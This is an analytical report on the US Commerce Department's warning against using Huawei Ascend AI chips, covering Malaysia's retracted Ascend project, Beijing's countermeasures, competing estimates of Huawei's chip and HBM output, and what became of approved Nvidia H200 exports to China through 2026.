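Six days after BIS issued the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to activate Ascend-powered AI servers "at national scale". Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, and the Chinese company DeepSeek would make one of its models available there. Bloomberg reviewed Teo's prepared remarks, and The Japan Times lists its story under Hawkins's name.

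The number is ambiguous because Teo did not specify the class of Ascend product, and a "unit" could be a chip or a whole server. If each unit were a server with eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the project would need 24,000 chips.

The missing detail also affects the legal analysis. If Malaysia had somehow acquired original Ascend 910s made by TSMC, the argument for a violation would fail at its first step. If the servers contained 910Bs or 910Cs, BIS would presume that US rules applied and that Huawei had broken them. The Malaysian operator would then have to ask Huawei for proof of the two authorisations. Without it, the buyer, the bank financing the purchase, the company storing the servers and the engineers maintaining them could all fall under General Prohibition 10. None could easily plead ignorance, because the guidance was already public. Under the broad reading that officials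 gave to industry groups, a company that updated the servers' software would also be at risk.

Teo had probably broken no American rule by giving a speech, because a speech is not a purchase. However, Lichtenbaum notes in passing that the regulations also forbid negotiations to facilitate a prohibited deal.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, quickly posted that "the full Chinese stack is here". He used the news to defend the administration's decision to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited sales of American AI chips to most countries. He argued that if Malaysia couldn't buy American chips, it would buy Chinese ones.

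On Tuesday, a day after the speech, Teo's office told Bloomberg it was retracting the remarks about Huawei. It gave no explanation. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2025). By Friday the Malaysian government had distanced itself from the whole project, according to *Malaysia retracts involvement in Huawei AI project amid US-China tensions* (Abu Bakar and Damazo-Santos, 2025).

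The guidance appears to have deterred Malaysia, whose government announced an Ascend project, attracted attention in Washington and backed away within about a day. But Malaysia had other reasons to be nervous. *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a longer version of the Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today, describes them. Oracle and other American companies were planning huge data centres in Malaysia and wanted to fill them with Nvidia chips. Trump officials were also drafting new controls on countries, including Malaysia, that they suspected of letting such chips leak to China. Two months later, as Hawkins also reported, Malaysia began requiring companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting high-performance American AI chips.

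Malaysia therefore had a lot to lose by annoying Washington, whatever the legal force of General Prohibition 10. Huawei's denial also makes it unclear whether there was a deal to deter. If a buyer had cancelled a signed contract and cited the guidance, that would be better evidence that the guidance deterred buyers, but no such case has become public. A fall in exports can't show the effect either, because in May 2025 nearly all Ascend chips were thought to be in China already, and Huawei had only a limited supply there.

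In September 2026, Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips after earlier holding back, this time for a $494 million sovereign AI project, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The government would have had little reason to reconsider the chips if it regarded them as legally off-limits.

### China's reply

The warning came days after American and Chinese negotiators agreed a trade truce in Geneva. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent, and China cut its own to 10 percent. On 15 May a Chinese spokesperson, He Yongqian, said the warning exposed Washington's "unilateral protectionist nature", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Slams US Over 'Bullying' on AI Chips in Sign of Discord* (2025).

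The department's softer wording did not satisfy Beijing. On 19 May, three days after the revision, China accused the United States of undermining the consensus reached in Geneva. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *China Accuses US of Violating Geneva Deal With Huawei Curbs* (2025) states the accusation more strongly than the article's text. The concessions described in Lim's *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (2025) were tariff cuts, so it is hard to call guidance on export controls a breach of their terms. China had a better case that the guidance broke the spirit of the truce. The United States would presumably cite Wolf's point that the guidance created no new control, but Beijing could answer that Washington had chosen that particular week to announce it to the world.

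After earlier complaints about the American measures, China's commerce ministry warned on 21 May that anyone who implemented them, or helped to, could be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law. That law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying other countries' restrictions on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

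The threat meant that a company with business in both countries could risk American penalties by servicing an Ascend server and Chinese penalties by refusing. Its safest course was to avoid Ascend chips and cite a reason other than the guidance, such as price or software. If companies did this, outsiders would find it even harder to measure how well the warning worked.

### Where the guidance stands in December 2026

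The guidance appears to be still in force. In late August 2025, after BIS's July reversal on chip design software, Lichtenbaum was still advising companies on how to comply with the Ascend warning. BIS made a major change to its chip rules in November 2026, but the long list of changes in the summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not include withdrawing the guidance.

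The new rule also leaves the first step in the guidance's argument unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that it formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

It also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion. If Ascend chips are subject to US rules, as BIS presumes, the requirement would seem to cover them too. But Nvidia is far more likely than Huawei to apply for a licence, so the rule may make American chips harder for local buyers to get in countries where Huawei hopes to compete. Sacks had warned in 2025 that such restrictions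 would help Huawei.

BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. Yet Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei launched in March 2026, and DeepSeek runs its latest models on the same line of chips, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). The 950PR is newer than the three models BIS named, but the guidance would cover it if its performance puts it in the 3A090 category. Washington has evidently tolerated these companies' open use of the chips, at least in public. The warning may still frighten banks or data centre operators elsewhere, which can't be sure of the same treatment.

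Hawkins and Gao Yuan have reported that Huawei was looking for AI chip customers abroad. In June 2026, Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, told the South China Morning Post that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its cloud and AI services there. Chen gave no timeline and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, is one of the chip's buyers.

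Chen's remarks show that Huawei had not given up on foreign markets after the warning, but they are not evidence of a sale or a firm plan. With a cloud service, Huawei would own and operate the chips, and a Brazilian or Mexican customer would rent computing time without buying, importing or storing anything. This arrangement matters because Huawei, already on the Entity List, has less to fear from another American penalty than its customers do. BIS might still argue that a customer who rents an Ascend chip is "using" it. The published guidance doesn't mention rented computing, so a cautious customer would need legal advice.

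## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Most Ascend chips go to customers inside China, so foreign buyers have little effect on Huawei's sales. Sales depend more on which other chips Chinese companies can get, and both Washington and Beijing have limited that choice since 2024.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

In September 2024, *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024) reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20, then the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could sell to China under US rules (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). The regulators issued guidance but no ban. Beijing did not want to handicap its own AI startups or raise tensions with the United States, according to Millennium Post's version of the story, *China urges local cos to stay away from Nvidia's chips*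 (2024). Officials would still tolerate foreign chips if they helped local companies build the best AI systems.

Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a republished Bloomberg story. The guidance came late in the year, so that total doesn't show how buyers responded to it.

Washington effectively banned H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within weeks of the reversal, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work.

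Beijing went further that September, when the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Japan Times lists its version of the story under Hawkins's name. The Financial Times reported the news first, and Vishnoi and Chan summarized it for Bloomberg in *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips. The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that can be repurposed for AI, so giving it up probably hurt them less than losing the H20 would have.

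These measures increased demand for Chinese chips but did not increase supply. Chinese companies needed millions of AI chips, according to the Gulf News version of Bloomberg's story. Huawei benefits from cancelled Nvidia orders only if it has chips to deliver.

### The published estimates

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). His figure was described as covering smartphone chips as well as AI chips, but it can't really have included phone chips, because Huawei sells millions of phones. A week later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, most of them for China. He also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security", Bloomberg's *US Says Export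 Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports.

The Wall Street Journal gave a figure four times as high, reporting that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 of its 910B and 910C chips that year to customers such as state telecommunications companies and ByteDance.

In September 2025, *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (Gao, 2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. By December, US officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025).

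Hawkins does not appear to have written any of the Bloomberg stories these figures come from. The 600,000 story has Gao Yuan's byline, and the other two have no byline on Bloomberg's pages.

| Published | Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal, cited by TrendForce | More than 800,000 in 2025 | 910B and 910C chips for delivery |
| June 2025 | Kessler, quoted by Bloomberg | 200,000 in 2025 | Ascend chips Huawei can make |
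| September 2025 | Unnamed people, cited by Gao | About 600,000 in 2026 | Finished 910Cs |
| September 2025 | Unnamed people, cited by Gao | Up to 1.6 million in 2026 | Dies for the whole Ascend line |
| December 2025 | US officials, according to one person cited by Bloomberg | "A few million" in 2026 | 910Cs Huawei can make |

### Converting dies into chips

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. A 910C combines two 910B processors in one package, as OODA Loop's *Huawei readies new AI chip for mass shipment* explains. The Journal's 800,000 chips could therefore contain between 800,000 dies (if all were 910Bs) and 1.6 million (if all were 910Cs).

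According to Gao's figures, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a successor with four dies each. The 910Cs would need 1.2 million dies and the successor 400,000, for a total of 1.6 million, the same number that Gao's sources gave for the whole Ascend line. Mistaking those dies for finished chips would more than double the estimate of Huawei's planned output, which was 700,000 chips.

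Huawei told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Those 300,000 chips need 600,000 dies, but Gao's sources put the year's total at up to one million dies. The remaining dies, up to 400,000, may have gone into 910Bs or into storage. Kessler's figure happens to match the 200,000 chips for outside customers, but there is no evidence that officials counted only those chips.

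The die totals included dies that Huawei already had in stock and factored in its internal estimates of yield, so they also don't measure how much silicon SMIC produced. Yield can change an estimate a great deal. Each 910C die covers about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group, so a standard 300mm wafer fits about 80. Suppose SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend. At a 20 percent yield, it would get 960,000 working dies a year, enough for 480,000 910Cs at two dies each. At 40 percent, it would get enough for 960,000. Outside analysts have to guess both the yield and the number of wafers.

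### Stockpiled dies and scarce memory

Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. The report estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. It calls the official figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Its 910C figure is also more than twice Gao's, so different units explain only part of the disagreement.

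Because of this stockpile, Huawei's shipments can't show how well SMIC makes AI chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies in a 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before finishing that many chips.

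China bought large amounts of HBM before US controls on it took effect. Washington announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, by SemiAnalysis's count. China's total supply came to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each.

The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, could not replace that stock quickly. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They therefore predicted that Huawei's output would fall that year unless the company could smuggle in more memory. They thought Huawei could make more than five million chips with unlimited HBM. Estimates could therefore differ by millions of chips depending on assumptions about memory, even among analysts who agreed about SMIC.

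### Why Trump allowed H200 sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

Bloomberg then reported the reasoning. Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei. They judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 advanced Blackwell chips. If Huawei already offered comparable systems, they reasoned, selling China the older H200 carried less risk and might keep Chinese developers using American technology. American customers would still have an 18-month advantage in the chips they could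 buy.

The account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who could at best show what officials believed about Huawei, not whether they were right. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Bloomberg that the administration wanted "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising security, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, but his statement does not confirm the technical assessment. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for months and met Trump privately a few days before the announcement, so Huawei's progress may not have been the only reason for the decision.

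The comparison of the two systems is plausible if it refers only to their total performance. CloudMatrix has 3.6 times as much memory as the NVL72 and more than twice the memory bandwidth, and it beats the Nvidia system on some measures of computing power, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei*. But it uses nearly four times as much electricity and more than five times as many accelerators. A buyer with plenty of power and no access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips might accept that. Huawei would still find it hard to supply many buyers, since all 600,000 of the 910Cs planned for 2026 would fill only about 1,560 systems.

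The estimate of a few million 910Cs is harder to believe. Even two million would need about 16 million stacks of HBM, more than China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM before Huawei started using it up. The officials' estimate had risen at least tenfold in six months. The low figure helped the administration argue that export controls were working, and the high one helped it justify relaxing them. The administration has not published the evidence that would explain the change, though the usefulness of both figures doesn't show bad faith.

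### The case that Huawei is falling behind

McGuire opposed the H200 decision and argued that Huawei's weakness showed the controls were working. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied the ratio would reach seventeen by late 2027. On paper, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, was less powerful than the 910C.

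McGuire also tested whether Huawei could make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. In the most generous scenario, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its total computing power as a share of Nvidia's would still fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and increasing production.

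The scenario for 2025 is less generous than McGuire suggests. McGuire calls 800,000 chips double the highest public estimate, but the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had already published figures of about that size. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's report gives 805,000 for 2025 and a similar low range only for 2026. McGuire's conclusion holds even at the higher number.

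A more important limitation is that Nvidia sells worldwide, while Huawei sells mainly in China. Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia's total output and still take much of the Chinese market, especially if Beijing keeps Nvidia out. Huawei also has Chinese rivals, such as the chip designer Cambricon, which planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025).

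The administration's plan depended on Chinese companies buying the H200, but it soon became unclear whether they would. Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, who had supported the policy, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." Sacks was citing news reports, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), so he was conceding a problem with the policy but not providing independent evidence of what China was doing.

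### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

To compare different chips, Epoch converts each into a number of Nvidia H100s, based on its theoretical processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is about 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and even the high end of Epoch's range is 6 percent. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are nearly seven times as powerful on average.

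The practical gap may be larger because Huawei's software is less mature. According to Epoch, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers.

Huawei avoided the fall in output that SemiAnalysis had predicted, largely by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires reading stored data repeatedly. The Ascend 950PR is designed for the first stage and can use slower memory. Epoch's estimate includes 750,000 of these chips, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of the 950DT, a version with faster memory for the second stage. Only 240,000 of the 950DTs would use Chinese HBM.

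That last number is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of what Chinese memory could support, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch based its model of CXMT's production partly on SemiAnalysis's figures. Both analyses still suggest that Huawei's output now depends more on memory than on logic dies. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models, but Huawei evidently found a use for it.

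Epoch expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times that year's domestic supply, which Epoch considers implausible, would raise it to about 11 percent. As CXMT expands, the weakness of Huawei's chips would gradually become a bigger problem than the shortage of HBM.

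Huawei has been more confident in public. On 17 September 2026, it introduced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, a computing cluster, and said it would launch the Ascend 970 and 980 chips in 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Epoch expects the 970 to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024. Epoch lists the Atlas 960 as having up to 15,488 chips. All the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be enough for about 97 clusters of that size. Connecting thousands of chips also creates congestion when distant ones exchange data, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well its design handles this.

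### What happened to the H200

Washington approved far more H200 sales than Chinese companies appear to have completed. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, though approval does not mean they bought the chips.

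Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. In January 2026 it asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (*China Asks Tech Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia H200 AI Chips*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, two unnamed people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, Reuters reported (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

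Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before halting shipments. Its forecast included no further sales, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt. The quarter's sales can't account for most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, about a tenth of the price Epoch gives for Nvidia's newer B300.

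McGuire had warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, but far fewer arrived. McGuire had also thought that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That is less likely now, because Beijing blocked most imports of the better H200 when it was offered, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.
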